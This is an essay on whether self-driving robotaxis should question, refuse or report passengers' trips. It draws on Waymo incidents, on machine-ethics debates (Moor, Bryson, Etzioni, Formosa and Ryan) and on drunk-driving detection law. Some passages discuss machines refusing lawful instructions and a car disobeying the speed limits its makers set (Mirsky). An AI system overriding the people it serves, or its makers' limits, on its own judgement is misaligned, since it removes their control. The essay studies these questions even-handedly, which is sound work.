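# Should a Self-Driving Car Refuse or Question Where Its Passenger Wants to Go?

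## The question and the cases that test it

An autonomous vehicle, also called a self-driving car or driverless car, drives itself with nobody on board responsible for the driving. The passenger gives a destination and the car finds its way there. Its designers can build a car that goes anywhere it may legally drive, or one that also considers why the passenger wants to go there and may then ask a question, refuse the trip or call the police. Human taxi drivers have always had this choice, and have mostly made it on the spot. For a car with no driver, somebody has to decide in advance or keep a person available by phone to decide.

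Two reported rides show what happens when a car does nothing but drive. Both involved Waymo, the leading American self-driving car company, which belongs to Google's parent, Alphabet.

In Los Angeles in January 2025, two people stole goods from a Ralphs grocery store. When security guards confronted them, one ran and the other ordered a Waymo, NBC Los Angeles reported. Police caught up with the car a few miles away. KTLA's *Robbery suspect in Southern California flees in driverless Waymo vehicle* reports that at least four patrol cars were behind it when it pulled over, and that officers surrounded it with guns drawn and arrested the man inside. In Fox 11 Los Angeles' *Robbery suspect tries to get away in Waymo car*, police attribute the stop to the patrol cars' lights and sirens, which Waymo's software recognises. The car would have pulled over the same way for a routine traffic stop. None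 of the three reports suggests that the car, or anyone at Waymo, had noticed a robbery.

The San Francisco ride came a year later, in January 2026. A man rode a Waymo to Hot 8 Yoga, a studio in the Marina District, left the car idling outside while he stole an armful of activewear, and rode off in it. According to Maxwell (2026), in *Suspected Thief Flees Scene In Waymo With Stolen Goods*, it took less than three minutes and was the first such case reported in the city. Surveillance footage described in The Daily Beast's *Suspect Uses Driverless Car to Flee Robbery* shows the Jaguar dropping him off, waiting through the theft and driving away.

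Sergeant Tim Faye, the detective on the case, expected the car to make his job easier, but it did not. TechSpot's *A thief used a Waymo as a getaway car* (2026) reports that by the time police filed their warrant in April, Waymo no longer had the interior video, and the exterior video came with faces blurred for privacy. The rider's account did not lead police to him either. Paul (2026), in *Police can't find shoplifter who fled in self-driving Waymo*, thinks it almost certain that the man used a burner account or a stolen phone. Police had arrested nobody by June. The studio's manager found the theft funny because the stolen goods were mostly men's shorts.

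In both cities the car followed an ordinary instruction from a customer. One suspect ended up in custody because police were close behind him with their lights on, and the other got away because they were not. A theft of shorts is a weak basis for a general theory, and Faye called it "highly unusual" for a suspect to use a Waymo at all. But the rides raise the question of what else either car could have done, and based on what information.

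### The parties to a ride

Both cars were robotaxis, autonomous vehicles that a company owns or runs and that customers hire by the ride. The Los Angeles Times' *Waymo expands to Torrance, Manhattan Beach and other corners of L.A. County* (2026) reports that Waymo's robotaxis operate in 15 American cities and compete with those of Zoox and Tesla, among others. In March 2026, Waymo itself reported 500,000 paid rides a week, according to InsideEVs' *Waymo Has Doubled Its Weekly Ridership In Under A Year*.

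The owner of a private driverless car would often be its passenger, and would expect of it roughly what people expect of any car they have paid for. A robotaxi's passenger, by contrast, is a customer who has accepted a company's terms, and the company can refuse him service much as a taxi firm can. The company also has staff who can look into the cabin and speak to him. A private car may have no such staff, so its refusals would depend more on software.

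Four parties have a stake in a robotaxi ride. The most obvious is the passenger, who may not be the account holder, as San Francisco police found.

The operator, the company that runs the service, writes the rules, and its remote staff apply many of them. Outsiders can easily miss what the staff do. In Phoenix in November 2026, an empty Waymo stopped among police vehicles and fallen tape at a crash scene. An officer contacted Waymo's support line, and the car then backed up and left by another route, according to Fox 10 Phoenix's *Video shows Waymo car cross police tape in Phoenix*. So when people say "the car" did something, they may be describing the actions of software, a remote employee, or both.

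Police are the next party, and they can pull the car over, call the support line, ask the operator for records or receive a call from it. In San Francisco that same month, a rider found a loaded handgun on the seat and told Waymo support. A specialist spoke to him, called 911 and, the company says, assured him that police would be told he was innocent. He still worried that officers would take him for the gunman, so he had the car pull over, got out and called the police himself. CBS News' *San Francisco Waymo passenger finds loaded gun in robotaxi* adds that Waymo, whose terms ban weapons, then used trip data to identify the account holder it held responsible.

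The last party is whoever is at the destination. The yoga studio had no contract with Waymo, could not contact the car outside its door and had no say in whether the car waited. If a passenger means harm, the people who live or work at the address bear most of it.

### What the operator can know about a trip

The operator of a self-driving car knows a good deal about its passenger, though not what matters most. Waymo (2026) states in its privacy policy that before a trip begins it has the rider's name, contact details and payment method, and for most riders a link to a Google account. It records the pickup and drop-off points, the route and the history of earlier trips, which it keeps for as long as the account stays active. It also stores any names riders give to their saved places and infers which destinations they visit often.

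Cameras inside the car record video throughout the trip, partly to check that riders follow the in-car rules, according to Waymo's *Fully autonomous FAQs*. The car also has microphones, but the policy allows audio recording in the cabin only during voice calls with Rider Support or when the rider turns on the microphones. Exterior microphones detect sirens, with safeguards meant to keep them from collecting human voices. On an ordinary ride, Waymo can therefore see a passenger drinking from a bottle but has no recording of what he says. This limit comes from policy rather than hardware, so a company could change it.

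Some of the gaps are deliberate. Waymo told reporters that it does not use facial recognition or other biometric identification, so a face on the cabin video can be matched to a name only if somebody recognises it. Waymo has not disclosed how long it keeps the video.

The policy's list omits the purpose of the trip, meaning what the passenger intends to do at or after the destination. Unless the passenger states the purpose, software or staff would have to infer it from evidence such as the address, the hour, the ride history and what the camera shows. In most cases that evidence is weak. For example, a man who goes to the same house every Friday night may be visiting his mother.

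### From complying to reporting

An operator or a car with some reason for concern can respond in six ways, all of which Waymo has used. They range roughly from the least intrusive to the most.

The first is to comply, as both getaway cars did. The second is for the car or an employee to question the rider and take the answer into account. Motor1's *Woman Gets In A Waymo* describes a mild case in which the company asked a rider about her age because she looked too young to ride alone.

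Warning someone means telling him what he must do or stop doing, but leaving the choice to him. In March 2024, a man climbed into the driver's seat of a Waymo that had just dropped off a passenger in Los Angeles and tried to put it in gear. According to the LAPD's *Suspect Arrested in Attempt Vehicle Theft of Fully Autonomous Ride-Hailing Service Vehicle* (2024), a Waymo representative told him through the car's speakers to get out, and called the police when he did not.

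A car refuses when it declines a trip or won't continue until something changes. InsideEVs described a TikTok video in which five friends squeezed into one car on Halloween and it would go no further until one of them got out.

Stopping a car mid-trip is harsher, because it leaves people somewhere they did not choose to be. When a man tried to steal a Waymo in Los Angeles at the start of 2025, a technician immobilised it and called the police, according to AZFamily's *How Waymo prevented a man in LA from stealing driverless vehicle* (2025). Waymo has done the same to paying passengers. In July 2026 it disabled a car in San Mateo, California, and called the police on the two 15-year-olds inside, who had allegedly been drinking and firing toy guns from the car. Michigan Public's *Waymo called the cops on teen riders, raising privacy concerns* (2026) reports that police, who had been told of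 a "firearm", made what they call a high-risk stop, then released the boys to their parents.

Reporting means telling the police, or someone else with power to act, what the operator has seen or suspects. Waymo did this again in September 2026, when it noticed two passengers with an assault rifle, according to *Waymo Calls Cops on Passengers With Assault Rifle* (Landymore, 2026).

The order of these responses is only rough. A report need not interrupt the ride, because the car can keep driving while someone makes the call, and the passenger may never find out who called. A sudden stop on a dark road could do more harm than a report. The responses can also occur together, as the stop and the call did in San Mateo. They still need separate treatment, because a suspicion strong enough to justify a question may be far too weak to justify sending the police.

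In all these incidents, Waymo reacted to something that a camera or an employee could observe in the car: a young-looking face, a stranger in the driver's seat, one passenger too many, or something that looked like a gun. Bruce Schneier, a security specialist quoted by Michigan Public, compares this kind of monitoring to a taxi driver's glance in the rear-view mirror. A refusal is condition-based if it depends on a checkable fact about the trip, the vehicle or the rider, and purpose-based if it depends on what somebody believes the passenger intends. None of these reports describes a purpose-based refusal.

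### How choosing a destination differs from choosing a crash

Most writing on the ethics of driverless cars is about whom the car should hit when it cannot avoid hitting someone, not whether it should refuse or question a passenger's destination. The question of whom to hit comes from the trolley problem, a thought experiment in which a runaway trolley will kill five workmen unless an observer diverts it to a side track, where it will kill one.

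Roff (2018), in *The folly of trolleys*, argues that the trolley problem misrepresents how a self-driving car makes decisions. The observer at the switch makes one choice knowing what each option will bring, whereas a car makes a long series of small choices without knowing for certain what will follow. Roff models this as a partially observed Markov decision process. At each step, the sensors reveal only part of the state of the world. The software keeps a belief, which is a probability distribution over the possible states based on its observations so far, and a policy maps that belief to an action. The best policy maximizes expected total reward, with later rewards counting for less than earlier ones. Engineers decide what earns a reward, and Roff thinks that decision deserves the attention the trolley problem has been getting.

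Roff fairly reports the philosopher Patrick Lin's defence of the trolley problem. Lin holds that these thought experiments isolate particular assumptions, such as whether the number of lives at stake matters, and that car designers, unlike the observer at the switch, have time to get the answer right.

Designers have that time for destinations too. The car also has minutes before it sets off to question the rider or put an employee on the line, compared with a fraction of a second in a crash. In a crash the car itself strikes someone, whereas a passenger who attacks his former wife does so after the ride, by his own decision. Refusing a trip leaves a person on the pavement, which can be serious at two in the morning but is seldom a choice between deaths.

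The uncertainty is harder to deal with, however. A car's sensors can measure the distance to a pedestrian and correct each reading with the next, but they can't measure what a man intends to do inside a house. Once he has gone in, the car normally gets no signal about whether its guess was right. Roff says a learning system needs a great many episodes with feedback before its beliefs are worth acting on, and she mentions a team at Carnegie Mellon University that let a drone crash 11,500 times so that it could learn to navigate. Nobody could use repeated failures like these to teach a car to judge whether a passenger is about to violate a restraining order.

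### Six test cases

Any rule about destinations has to work for very different kinds of trips. This section uses six trips as tests, the first from a 2014 essay by Lin.

- In the *restraining order* case, a rider enters the home address of a person whom a court has barred him from approaching. He gives no reason for the trip and behaves normally in the car.
- In the *getaway* case, a rider has just stolen from a shop and wants to go to an unremarkable address across town. The theft is over before the ride begins, and no police car is in sight.
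- In the *spoken threat* case, a rider says aloud on the way to an address that he is going to hurt the person who lives there. He may mean it, or he may be joking or letting off steam.
- In the *intoxicated rider* case, a plainly drunk passenger gets in and asks the car to take him somewhere. He will not be driving, but he may be unable to look after himself or to say clearly where he wants to go.
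- In the *hospital emergency* case, a rider with a gravely ill companion demands that the car run red lights to reach a hospital. The destination and the purpose are beyond reproach, and only the manoeuvre is illegal.
- In the *clinic* case, a rider asks to go to a clinic for a treatment that one state allows and a neighbouring state penalises. Her trip starts in the state that penalises it and ends in the state that allows it.

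## Whether a car can be an ethical agent or only a tool

In the restraining order case, a car might turn the rider down because the address is on a list of places he may not go, or because its software has weighed what he could do there against his freedom to travel. The rider would see the same message either way, but the two refusals need very different machines. Machine ethics, the field that studies how to give machines moral reasoning, has had a name since 1987. Since at least 2008, it has also had critics who think nobody should build a machine that does this kind of weighing.

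### Moor's four kinds of machine

In *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots*, the philosopher James Moor sorts machines by how much ethics is involved in what they do. An *ethical impact agent* is any machine whose actions have ethical consequences, intended or not. His example is a digital watch that encourages its owner to be on time. Every car is an ethical impact agent, including the two Waymos used as getaway cars.

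An *implicit ethical agent* is a machine whose designers built ethical considerations into it, usually for safety or security. A cash machine checks that the customer has the money and often limits daily withdrawals, but its software contains no concept of honesty or theft. Waymo's cars are implicit ethical agents when they pull over for a siren.

A car that blocks addresses listed in a court order would be one too. Suppose the operator attaches the order to a rider's account. When he enters a destination, the software checks it against the list and declines the trip if it finds a match. A judge has already decided that he must stay away, and a programmer has written the rule, so the car only has to compare addresses. It would refuse the trip even if the person he threatened had moved out last week, and it would take him to the house next door.

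An *explicit ethical agent* can process ethical information about many different situations and work out what to do, including when principles conflict. Moor describes it as acting from ethics and not merely according to ethics. In the spoken threat case, an explicit agent would need to represent the harm to the person at the address, the passenger's freedom to go where he likes and the chance that he is joking, and to decide which of these should prevail.

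A *full ethical agent* makes ethical judgements too, but it also has consciousness, free will and intentionality (the capacity to have thoughts about things). Moor's example is the normal adult human, so a taxi driver who refuses a fare is a full ethical agent. No car is one, and Moor doubted that any robot would be in the foreseeable future.

A car can therefore refuse some trips, including some because of their purpose, without any moral reasoning of its own. An operator could program its cars to decline any trip that a statistical model scores above a fixed level of risk, or to stop whenever a passenger says he is going to kill someone. The second rule would also stop the car for a passenger quoting a film. But a car could follow either rule without understanding ethics, because the engineers would have done the moral reasoning when they chose the risk level or the phrase.

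The boundary between implicit and explicit agents is not sharp. Moor (2007), in *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics*, accepts that the difference may sometimes be only one of degree. Formosa and Ryan, in *Making Moral Machines*, describe a car that, when it cannot avoid a crash, counts the pedestrians in each lane and swerves towards the smaller number because that maximises happiness. They class it as a very simple explicit agent. But a programmer could delete the happiness principle, keep the counting, and get an implicit agent that steers exactly the same way. Unlike an implicit agent, an explicit agent ought to be able to cope with situations for which nobody wrote a rule.

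Wandmacher (2016), in *The Bright Line of Ethical Agency*, argues that Moor's weaker ethical agents are not agents at all. If so, a car that refuses a trip after checking a list should not be called an agent, though its passenger still has to find another way to travel.

Writers also disagree about which machines count as *artificial moral agents*. Byford, Fossa and colleagues (2019) include both implicit and explicit agents. *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents* (van Wynsberghe and Robbins, 2018) uses a narrower definition, which requires the machine to reason morally without real-time human input and about more than safety and security. The narrower usage is more helpful here because the wider one would include a cash machine. In this section, the term means a machine that selects its actions by moral considerations, whether or not anyone can blame it for them.

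How much an explicit agent would have to understand depends on what it judges. Formosa and Ryan distinguish machines that handle moral problems in one domain from machines that could handle them in almost any. They think engineers could already build simple machines of the first kind, such as the car that counts pedestrians. Judging passengers' purposes would span many domains, because people take cars to do nearly everything that people do. To judge whether a man is going to his former wife's house to attack her or to collect their daughter, software would need a good deal of common sense about families. In 2009, Moor called computers' lack of common sense probably the most serious objection to robot ethics. Software has since become far better with ordinary language, but it still has no access to what the passenger has kept to himself.

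### The tool view

According to the tool view, machines should carry out lawful instructions, and moral judgement belongs to the people who make, run and use them. Its defenders argue from different premises.

Johnson and Miller's *Un-making artificial moral agents* (2008) responds to the philosophers Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders, who had set conditions under which an artificial agent could count as a moral agent. According to van Wynsberghe and Robbins, Johnson and Miller insist that designers keep responsibility "tethered to humans". This demand makes sense if somebody must always answer for what a machine does and the machine itself cannot. A car that checks a court's list meets it easily, because a rider who thinks the refusal was a mistake can take it up with the court or the operator. If the refusal came from a model trained on millions of rides, the rider might have trouble finding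 anybody who could explain it.

In *Robots Should Be Slaves*, Bryson (2010) writes that people design, manufacture, own and operate robots, and determine their goals, either directly or by choosing how the robots learn. She concludes that responsibility for a robot works as it does for any other tool. The operator is responsible for any damage, but can sue the manufacturer if poor manufacturing caused it. By "slaves" she means servants that people own. She argues that servants are useful as long as having them dehumanises nobody, that a robot can be a servant without being a person, and that it would be wrong to let people think their robots are persons.

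She also worries that companies will use machines to shed responsibility. When a train fails to make its scheduled stop at an unstaffed station at six on a Sunday morning, nobody is there to apologise or arrange a taxi to the airport. A robotaxi operator could avoid responsibility for refusals in the same way. If a robotaxi refuses to take a woman home at two in the morning, she needs someone who can hear her side and change the decision, and telling her that the car made an ethical choice wouldn't help.

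A car that is only a tool can still refuse a destination. Bryson objects to talk of machines "taking ethical decisions" and prefers to talk of machines "operated correctly within the limits we set for them". A list of blocked addresses is such a limit. She also thinks it might be sensible to program a robot to detect and report ill treatment, and perhaps to avoid the abuser until its owner knows, if the abuser is not the owner.

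That last assumption matters for cars because the owner of a private car is often its passenger, so a car that refuses a trip is often disobeying the person it should serve. But a robotaxi that turns a customer away on the company's instructions is doing what its owner wants, and Bryson's argument gives no ground for objecting. The dispute is then between the customer and the company, and calling the car a tool doesn't settle who should get their way.

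Etzioni and Etzioni (2017), in *Incorporating Ethics into Artificial Intelligence*, apply the tool view to driverless cars. They accept that these cars have a fair amount of autonomy, in the sense that a car can work out how much to slow down on a slick road without an instruction for that case, but they deny that this amounts to moral autonomy. They borrow an example from the military ethicist George Lucas, that a Roomba vacuum cleaner adapts to the room it is in but can't abandon the job on moral grounds.

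They also doubt that anyone could put ethics into a car. A car programmed with a moral theory would inherit that theory's known failings. The writer Benjamin Constant complained in 1797 that Kant's ban on lying would oblige a person to tell a murderer where his intended victim is. A car that accepts every lawful destination has much the same problem. A car that instead learns from what people do will pick up common habits, including speeding and tailgating.

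Lawmakers have already settled many ethical questions about driving, such as whether to stop at a stop sign, and the Etzionis propose that the car simply obey the law on these. Individuals would decide what the law leaves open, such as whether to stop for a hitchhiker. Since few people will bother to adjust many settings, the Etzionis suggest an "ethics bot", a program that infers a person's moral preferences from past behaviour and applies them to the car. If a man buys recycled paper and gives money to the Sierra Club, an environmental group, the bot might have his car turn off its engine at stops. Some preferences could be harmful, but the Etzionis reply that society leaves to individuals only the choices it considers not significantly harmful.

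This gives a clear answer in the hospital emergency case. The law forbids running the red light, and if that is a bad rule, legislators should change it. The restraining order case is harder, because the law forbids the man to approach the house but doesn't forbid a car to drive down the street. A car that obeys every traffic law will take him to the door, and an ethics bot that has studied his habits might infer that he would like to go. The Etzionis could answer that his preferences count only where the law leaves him free, and here it doesn't. But someone or something would still have to recognise that the law forbids this trip. That is easy with a court order on file, but recognising it from a spoken threat takes the kind of judgement they hoped to avoid. In the clinic case, there are two legal decisions, and they conflict.

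They distinguish AI "partners", which assist people, from AI "minds", which replace them, and they concede that a machine that really replaced people would have to make moral decisions. Their example of an AI mind is the car without a steering wheel or brake pedal that Google was developing in the project that became Waymo. By their own classification, then, a robotaxi seems to need ethics.

The concession is broader than necessary for destinations. Calling a car autonomous means only that nobody is responsible for driving it. A company can still make an employee responsible for deciding which trips to accept, so a robotaxi can drive itself and remain a partner in choosing the destination.

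### The reasons for building a moral machine

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins argue that machine ethicists bear the burden of justifying artificial moral agents. They find all their reasons inadequate and call for a moratorium on selling robots that supposedly have ethical reasoning skills. Formosa and Ryan respond to each objection and conclude that some machines, in some settings, should be artificial moral agents. Their main example is a self-driving car in a crash. Several of these exchanges lead to different conclusions when the car is assessing a passenger's purpose instead.

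Some machine ethicists say that moral machines are inevitable because robots are moving into hospitals, homes and battlefields, where decisions have moral consequences. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins reply that a machine can work in such places without being given a moral role. Corti, for example, is software that detects signs of a heart attack in an emergency caller's speech and breathing, but the human operator decides what to do. Formosa and Ryan accept this example but say that a crash is different because the car has no time to consult a person. There are usually minutes to review a destination, so Formosa and Ryan's reasoning supports a system like Corti for this case, in which software flags a trip and an employee decides.

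The number of rides complicates this, since no staff could consider the purpose of every trip Waymo's cars make. Formosa and Ryan would let a machine decide where leaving the decision to humans is too slow or inefficient, and an operator might well argue that having humans review every trip is too inefficient. Software that selects which trips an employee sees also makes a judgement of sorts, since the trips it doesn't select go ahead.

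The argument from harm is that robots can hurt people and so need to recognise and resolve moral problems. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins reply that lifts can hurt people too, and engineers solved this by putting sensors in the doors. They want safe machines and think that calling them moral only causes confusion. Their reply works for lift doors, but a car can drive flawlessly and still deliver an attacker to his victim. Formosa and Ryan argue that safety engineering is not enough when inaction allows harm, when a machine must weigh one person's safety against another's, or when safety conflicts with a value such as autonomy. In the spoken threat case, doing nothing may allow an attack, while preventing it means interfering with a man who may have been joking. Their argument applies here only partly, because they add that a machine should decide only if leaving the matter to a human is impossible,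 too slow, too inefficient or otherwise inappropriate. A car with a support line will often not meet that condition.

Complexity is a weaker reason for giving a car moral competence when the issue is where its passenger wants to go. The argument is that nobody can foresee everything a sophisticated robot will do, so it needs moral competence to govern its own behaviour. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins would restrict where the robot operates instead. AlphaGo, Google's program for the board game Go, makes moves that its designers can't predict, but this harms nobody because all it does is play Go. Formosa and Ryan reply that confining driverless cars to special zones, free of pedestrians and human drivers, would leave everyone else at the mercy of more dangerous human drivers. With destinations, however, the unpredictability comes from the passenger, and an operator that confined its cars to a few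 streets still wouldn't know what passengers would do after getting out.

Machine ethicists also hope that moral machines will earn public trust. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins ask whether the public is supposed to trust the algorithm, its designer or the process that produced it. They also find it inconsistent to expect a machine to be both unpredictable and trustworthy. Formosa and Ryan distinguish confidence that a thing will behave as usual from trust based on understanding why someone acts. They admit that moral discretion can reduce that confidence, since a weapon that may hold back when it detects a child is harder to predict than an ordinary bomb. In their view, trust doesn't settle the matter either way. A passenger leaving a bar at closing time wants a car that will certainly take her home, but someone with a restraining order against a former partner may have more confidence in a car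 that sometimes refuses. An operator who promises that moral reasoning will increase public trust therefore has to specify which of these people it means.

Preventing immoral use comes closest to the question of a passenger's purpose. In the 2012 film *Robot & Frank*, a retired burglar persuades his robot to help him steal again, which raises the question of whether the robot should have been able to evaluate the request. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins object that such an ability could restrict human autonomy, and that it is often unclear what counts as misuse. They imagine a woman who has been drinking at home with her partner when an argument turns violent. She runs to her car, but its breathalyser detects alcohol and the car won't start. Formosa and Ryan think this example is an argument against the simple device, because a breathalyser can't consider the violence, whereas a moral machine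 could at least try to judge what would be right.

They have a point, because the breathalyser is an implicit agent and its rule fails her. But a better moral reasoner would fail her too unless it knew about the violence. The car mainly lacks information, and the simplest way to supply it is to let her tell somebody. A driverless car would also avoid the original problem, since she would be a passenger and her drinking would be no reason to stop her leaving.

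In another of Formosa and Ryan's examples, an elderly woman asks her robot for a fourth glass of wine. They compare the robot with a human relative, who should usually fetch the drink out of respect for her choice. A car with moral reasoning might therefore refuse fewer trips than a car with a fixed rule, because good judgement includes knowing when not to interfere.

Formosa and Ryan also argue that machines may sometimes make better moral decisions than people. In a crash, a human driver acts on instinct, while software may have time to weigh moral considerations. Software doesn't have that advantage over a taxi driver who hears a threat from the back seat, because the driver has time to think and can ask what the passenger meant. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins fear that people who hand moral decisions to machines will lose the skill of making them. Formosa and Ryan take this worry seriously,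 and they expect people to keep making many of the less urgent decisions themselves, perhaps with advice from a machine.

### Nyholm's supervised cars

Nyholm (2017), in *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems*, takes a position between the two camps. He thinks it makes sense to attribute fairly sophisticated kinds of agency to automated cars, but he denies that they act independently of people. Humans initiate, supervise and manage what the car does, so he describes this as a collaboration between humans and a robot. He concludes that there is much less reason to worry about responsibility gaps, cases in which a machine causes harm and nobody can fairly be blamed.

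Nyholm's account describes an ordinary robotaxi ride well. The passenger starts the trip, remote staff can step in, and engineers update the software. It fits the restraining order case less well, because the passenger wants to reach the house and an operator that knows about the order wants to keep him away. Even if the car acts under human supervision, its designers still have to decide whose supervision should count. This is harder in a private car, where the passenger may be the only supervisor and a refusal means that the car stops deferring to him. Nyholm's account could accommodate that refusal only by treating the manufacturer as a supervisor too.

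It is also debatable whether a machine with no aims of its own can collaborate with anyone. If it can't, a supervised car is just an unusually capable tool, and Nyholm's view is close to the tool view.

Either way, a supervised car could still be designed to accept every lawful destination, check addresses against a court's list or weigh the passenger's reasons. But Nyholm undercuts one objection to the last design, which is that the car would have to be an independent moral agent with no human supervising it.

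### Judging, acting and taking the blame

Arguments about whether a car is an agent or a tool often conflate three questions that can have different answers: whether the car can judge a trip, whether it should act on that judgement, and who is to blame if things go wrong.

Whether a car can judge is largely an empirical matter. Moor argues that it needn't be conscious to do so, just as a chess program needn't be conscious to play well. He would test a robot by comparing its decisions with people's or by asking it to justify them, and he prefers justifications because people disagree so much about ethics. In *Ethics, Safety, and Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman, Kuipers et al., 2021), a roundtable, the computer scientist Benjamin Kuipers similarly wants an explanation of how a robot represents and uses ethical knowledge before anyone deploys the robot. If a car assessed passengers' purposes,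 someone would also need to check its justifications against the facts. For example, "He said he would hurt her" would be a good reason to refuse a trip, but the car might have misunderstood a passenger who was talking about beating her at tennis.

Even a car that judges well may not be entitled to act on its judgement. Moor gives the example of a robot competent to decide what a woman should have for her next meal. She would probably, and rightly, prefer to decide for herself. Likewise, a car might correctly infer that its passenger is on his way to gamble away his savings, but that would not entitle it to turn round. Moor does think a robot might sometimes be the better choice, for instance in distributing aid after a disaster like Hurricane Katrina, where he considers the human relief effort dangerously incompetent. Even where some action is justified, the car could report its suspicion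 to an employee without refusing the trip or calling the police.

The tool view is strongest on the question of blame. Moor himself says that people could hold a faulty robot causally responsible and then repair it, much as they do with a faulty boiler. Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf (2008), in *The ethics of designing artificial agents*, argue that designers keep strong moral responsibility even for an agent that can learn and modify itself. Formosa and Ryan are less sure that one person is always responsible. They compare a robot's owner to a dog's owner, who can be responsible for what the dog does without fully controlling it. They think regulation could assign responsibility to manufacturers or owners where it would otherwise be unclear.

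Even if a car can't be blamed for its decisions, it doesn't follow that it should never judge or refuse a request. Nobody can sensibly blame a breathalyser, yet it stops drunk drivers. If a robotaxi refuses to take a man to his mother's house because its software has mistaken him for a stalker, he can reasonably demand an explanation from the company, whether the software matched an address or weighed his reasons for going.

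## What a machine can refuse, and on what grounds

A car can refuse an instruction on three grounds. It can refuse a manoeuvre, such as running a red light, and still take the passenger where he wants to go. It can refuse because of a condition, such as an address outside the company's service area. It can also refuse because of the passenger's supposed purpose. Cars already refuse on the first two grounds, so routinely that hardly anybody calls it refusing. Roboticists have also written procedures for machines to decide whether to carry out an instruction. These procedures work well for manoeuvres and conditions but help little when a passenger hides his purpose.

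### Refusing a manoeuvre

Many new cars brake on their own when they are about to hit something and the driver has not reacted, using sensors that measure the distance and closing speed. A 2024 federal rule will require these systems in new American cars. They will have to brake at up to 90 mph for another vehicle and up to 45 mph for a pedestrian. In November 2026 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety in the United States, proposed moving the deadline from September 2029 to September 2031, according to *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026). The agency's head said the technology had progressed less than expected.

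The European Union requires a milder intervention for speeding. Every new car sold there since July 2024 has intelligent speed assistance, which reads the limit from road signs with a camera, or takes it from a digital map, and compares it with the car's speed. If the driver goes too fast, the car warns him with a sound or vibration, pushes the accelerator pedal back against his foot, or reduces power. The driver can override the system by pressing harder on the pedal.

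A robotaxi has no driver to correct, so refusing a manoeuvre means refusing a passenger's request. *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* (Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues, 2026) gives three examples. One passenger orders an illegal U-turn to save time and argues that the street is empty and has no cameras. The taxi declines because the turn is illegal whether or not anyone is watching. Another passenger orders the same U-turn because he needs to get to a hospital. The taxi declines again, but he forces it to make the turn. The third passenger wants the taxi to leave the road, which would be safe for him but would damage the taxi, and it refuses.

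The two U-turns differ only in the reason for making them, so purpose can matter even to a decision about how to drive. But the car doesn't need to infer that a man is taking a gravely ill friend to hospital, because he has every reason to say so, whereas a man on his way to hurt his former wife has good reason to keep his purpose quiet.

Mirsky (2025), in *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience*, goes further than the U-turn example. She suggests that a self-driving car with fixed speed limits might break them when a passenger is having a medical emergency. The Etzionis, who want cars to obey traffic law, would not allow this. In Mirsky's example, the car helps its passenger by disobeying the limits its makers set, so the ability to disobey needn't always work against the person on board.

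### Refusing because of a condition

Before starting a car fitted with an alcohol interlock, the driver blows into a tube, and the engine won't start if the alcohol in his breath is above a set limit. Many interlocks require more samples during the drive, but if the driver fails one, they record the failure or sound the horn and leave the engine running. In the United States, interlocks are mostly installed in the cars of people with drunk-driving convictions. NHTSA's *Advanced Impaired Driving Prevention Technology* (2026), a report to Congress, describes them as proven to prevent drunk driving in that group.

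Section 24220 of the Infrastructure Investment and Jobs Act of 2021 orders the government to require technology in new passenger cars that detects impaired drivers without any action by the people in the car. The technology may monitor a person's driving for signs of impairment, detect whether the driver's blood alcohol is at or above the legal limit, or do both. If it detects impairment, it must be able to "prevent or limit motor vehicle operation".

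The Independent's *Federal law would stop the cars of drunk or impaired drivers* lists the sensors regulators could choose from, including cabin-air monitors, fingertip readers and scanners that track eye and head movements. NHTSA's earlier notice, *Advanced Impaired Driving Prevention Technology* (2024), considered alcohol, drowsiness and distraction but left out drugs because drug-detection technology was immature and had no testing protocol.

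Carmakers don't have to install any of this until the agency issues a final rule, as *Car 'Kill Switches' Aren't Coming In 2027* (Hughes, 2026) points out. The act set a deadline of November 2024 for that rule and allowed an extension of up to three years. The agency asked the public for information in January 2024 and received more than 3,000 comments, but its report of February 2026 gives no date for a rule. In October it still had not formally proposed one, according to Blaze Media's *KILL-SWITCH UPDATE* (2026), a column hostile to the mandate.

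Opponents have tried to end the mandate. In January 2026 the House of Representatives voted 268 to 164 against removing its funding. Two Republican congressmen then offered amendments to repeal section 24220 (Roy, 2026, *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119-27*; Burlison, 2026, *Amendment Offered by Mr. Burlison of Missouri*). Critics call the technology a "kill switch" and say the government would use it to control people's cars. Even the column in Blaze Media concedes that the law creates no button for police to shut a car down. Thomas Massie, the congressman behind the funding vote, has the better objection that the car could be wrong. He imagines a mother who swerves in a snowstorm to avoid a neighbour's pet, and whose car then classifies her as impaired and deactivates itself.

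NHTSA says that detection of drunk drivers still goes wrong unacceptably often near the legal limit. It says even a system that was right 99.9 per cent of the time could make millions or tens of millions of mistakes a year, stopping some sober drivers and letting some drunk ones go. The agency knows of no technology that is claimed to come anywhere near that accuracy. Its estimate of the mistakes may be too low, because Americans make about 227 billion driving trips a year, and one mistake in every thousand would come to 227 million.

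It also distinguishes between detecting alcohol before the trip starts and detecting it on the road. Keeping a parked car still is probably effective, but stopping a moving car in its lane could cause a crash. The same risk applies to a robotaxi that detects a problem with its passenger halfway through a ride, although it can drive itself to a safe place before stopping.

The passenger in the intoxicated rider case would fail an interlock and any test under section 24220, but neither result would be a reason to refuse him a robotaxi, because he isn't driving. If he has his own car nearby, the reading is a reason to take him. A condition justifies refusal only because of the risks it brings, and for a drunk passenger those are falling asleep, being sick or getting out somewhere unsafe. An operator that applied the rule for drivers to passengers would turn away the people whom robotaxis could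 keep from driving drunk.

Robotaxi companies also set conditions of their own. They probably refuse trips most often because the destination is outside their service area. The app checks the address before offering a ride, and a passenger can't get an exception by giving a good reason for the trip. The company may not have mapped the streets there, or may lack a permit.

Age is harder to check. Waymo's ordinary accounts are for adults, and in 2025 it introduced accounts in Phoenix for riders aged 14 to 17, each linked to a parent's account. The company knows what age the account holder gave, but somebody else may get into the car. It then has to rely on how the rider looks on camera, and an employee may ask the rider's age, as one did with the woman who seemed too young to ride alone. A rider can prove their age with an identity card. Waymo's rules on weapons and the number of passengers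 also concern things a camera can show, though the images can be misread, as they were with the boys carrying toy guns in San Mateo.

### Conditions that stand in for purposes

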